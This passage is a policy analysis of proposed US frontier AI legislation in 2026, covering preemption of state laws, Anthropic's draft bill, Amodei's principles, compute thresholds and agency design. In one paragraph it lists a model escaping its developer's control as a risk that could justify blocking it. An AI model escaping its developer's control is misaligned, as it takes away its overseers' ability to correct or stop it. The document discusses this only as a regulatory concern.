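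The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If that version passed, 10^26 would be a national minimum, and a state could presumably adopt a stricter threshold. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues consider it unclear what form the party's work on AI will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

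#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic turned its June proposals into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's main duties, including testing, safety plans, public reports on new models and reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours.

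The government could block a model only if officials could foresee a risk that it would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

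This is a test of likely harm rather than capability. Even if testers showed that a model could take over well-defended networks, the government would still have to persuade the judge that someone was likely to use it for a very large attack soon. Requiring court approval would clearly benefit Anthropic, which had to withdraw Fable 5 in June without a hearing, and it would also protect other developers from an arbitrary decision. But safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

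#### Dario Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

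The fifth principle is the most relevant to thresholds. In September, Amodei suggested either limiting the compute that companies use for research on new capabilities or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh explains in *AI* (2026) that Amodei now prefers the second option because it rewards developers for making models safer instead of just slowing them down. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could block training as well as release, even without an imminent danger. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train.

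The fifth principle would clearly handle model B better than the draft bill does if the agency tested models of that size. B's hacking ability could be enough to require safeguards, without anyone having to predict an attack. But a rule that covered only the largest developers would still miss B.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a financial interest in these rules. It had gone public two weeks earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A law that slowed every American developer equally could help Anthropic keep its position, although it would also bind Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, alleges that the outside evaluators have close ties to the company. The column gives no example of a biased evaluation, but a law could reasonably bar evaluators from taking money from the developers they assess.

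Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their ban would also need a capability test, and a test for whether people could control a system that doesn't exist yet would be much harder to write than a test of hacking ability.

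OpenAI published a legislative proposal eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified the limits on state law in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. Those limits would spare OpenAI from stricter rules in places such as California, but whether a capability rule works depends on the missing details.

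#### David Sacks and the 10^25 figure

Anthropic's June proposals adopted a line at 10^25 FLOP from the EU's AI Act. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in an October post about the draft bill that this line would burden small developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post, in which he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

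Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Amodei's essay appeared. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that rich companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The 10^27 figure is an estimate, because the leading developers don't publish their training compute. The objection applies more to the draft bill than to Amodei's essay, since his fifth principle relies on capability thresholds.

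Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer identifies the most advanced models. A run of that size costs about $3.5 million, which many startups can afford. Whether the bill would burden them depends on whether it includes the size conditions in the June proposals. If it does, a startup with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Otherwise, one run above 10^25 FLOP would bring it under the law. Baker Botts describes the conditions as part of the June framework but does not confirm that they are in the bill.

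The word "eventually" is partly justified even with the size conditions, because more software companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as they add AI to their products. A fixed dollar figure therefore becomes outdated too. Congress could fix this by adjusting the figure regularly and defining AI revenue narrowly. Sacks's background gives him a reason to care about startups' costs, just as Anthropic has a reason to favour rules it already follows.

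#### A definition that a federal agency keeps current

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the US government's testing centre, define frontier models by capabilities relevant to serious risks. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. The Center calls the cost of covering harmless models a "compliance tax". It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

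The Center's proposal would correct the main fault of a fixed compute line, but its two aims may conflict. The Center wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and also to cover relatively few models. If 50 models could break into well-defended networks, no definition could do both, so Congress would need to tell CAISI which aim comes first.

### Can a rule be both predictable and up to date?

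The main objection to flexible standards is that a developer may spend tens of millions of dollars on a model before it knows what the law requires. This is a serious problem for a definition that compares each model with the best ones available. Suppose a company starts training in January and expects its model to be well behind the leaders by October. If two rivals delay their releases, the model could match the best on the market, and the company would take on legal duties because of those delays.

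A threshold for a particular hazard is easier to plan for. A carmaker knows the legal emissions limit before it designs an engine, even though it doesn't know exactly how the engine will perform. A law could likewise establish in advance that a model needs safeguards if it can take over a network with active defenders. The developer would still be unsure how its model would score, but it could test early versions during training and prepare safeguards in case they were needed. It can't do this properly if the threshold is secret, as under the US order of June 2026. An agency can publish the standard and sample tasks while keeping the test questions private.

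Fixed thresholds have the opposite fault, because efficiency gains soon outdate them. Rules written too early can also aim at the wrong thing. Amodei gave this as a reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, since detailed rules might have created pointless duties and missed the most important risks.

A law can avoid the worst of both problems if Congress names the hazards and decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold, while the agency revises the compute filter once a year. A training run would keep the filter that applied when it began, provided it finished within 12 months. Giving developers this certainty carries little risk, because at worst a few models would miss a round of testing, and the agency could still call one in for testing if it had specific evidence of danger.

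Developers should not get the same guarantee for the tests. If testers found a much better harness in March, they should use it on a model due for release in April, even if the model's training began the year before. The agency could give 60 days' notice of ordinary changes and act faster in an emergency, with a court reviewing the decision soon afterwards.

The agency's independence matters as much as its timetable. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite legal scholars who consider ad hoc restrictions by the executive, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's models, less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, which would take time to set up and staff. CAISI already tests models, so it could start sooner, but it would need legal authority to require access and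 protection from pressure to favour or punish particular companies. Without that protection, officials could use a flexible standard to negotiate different rules with each developer.
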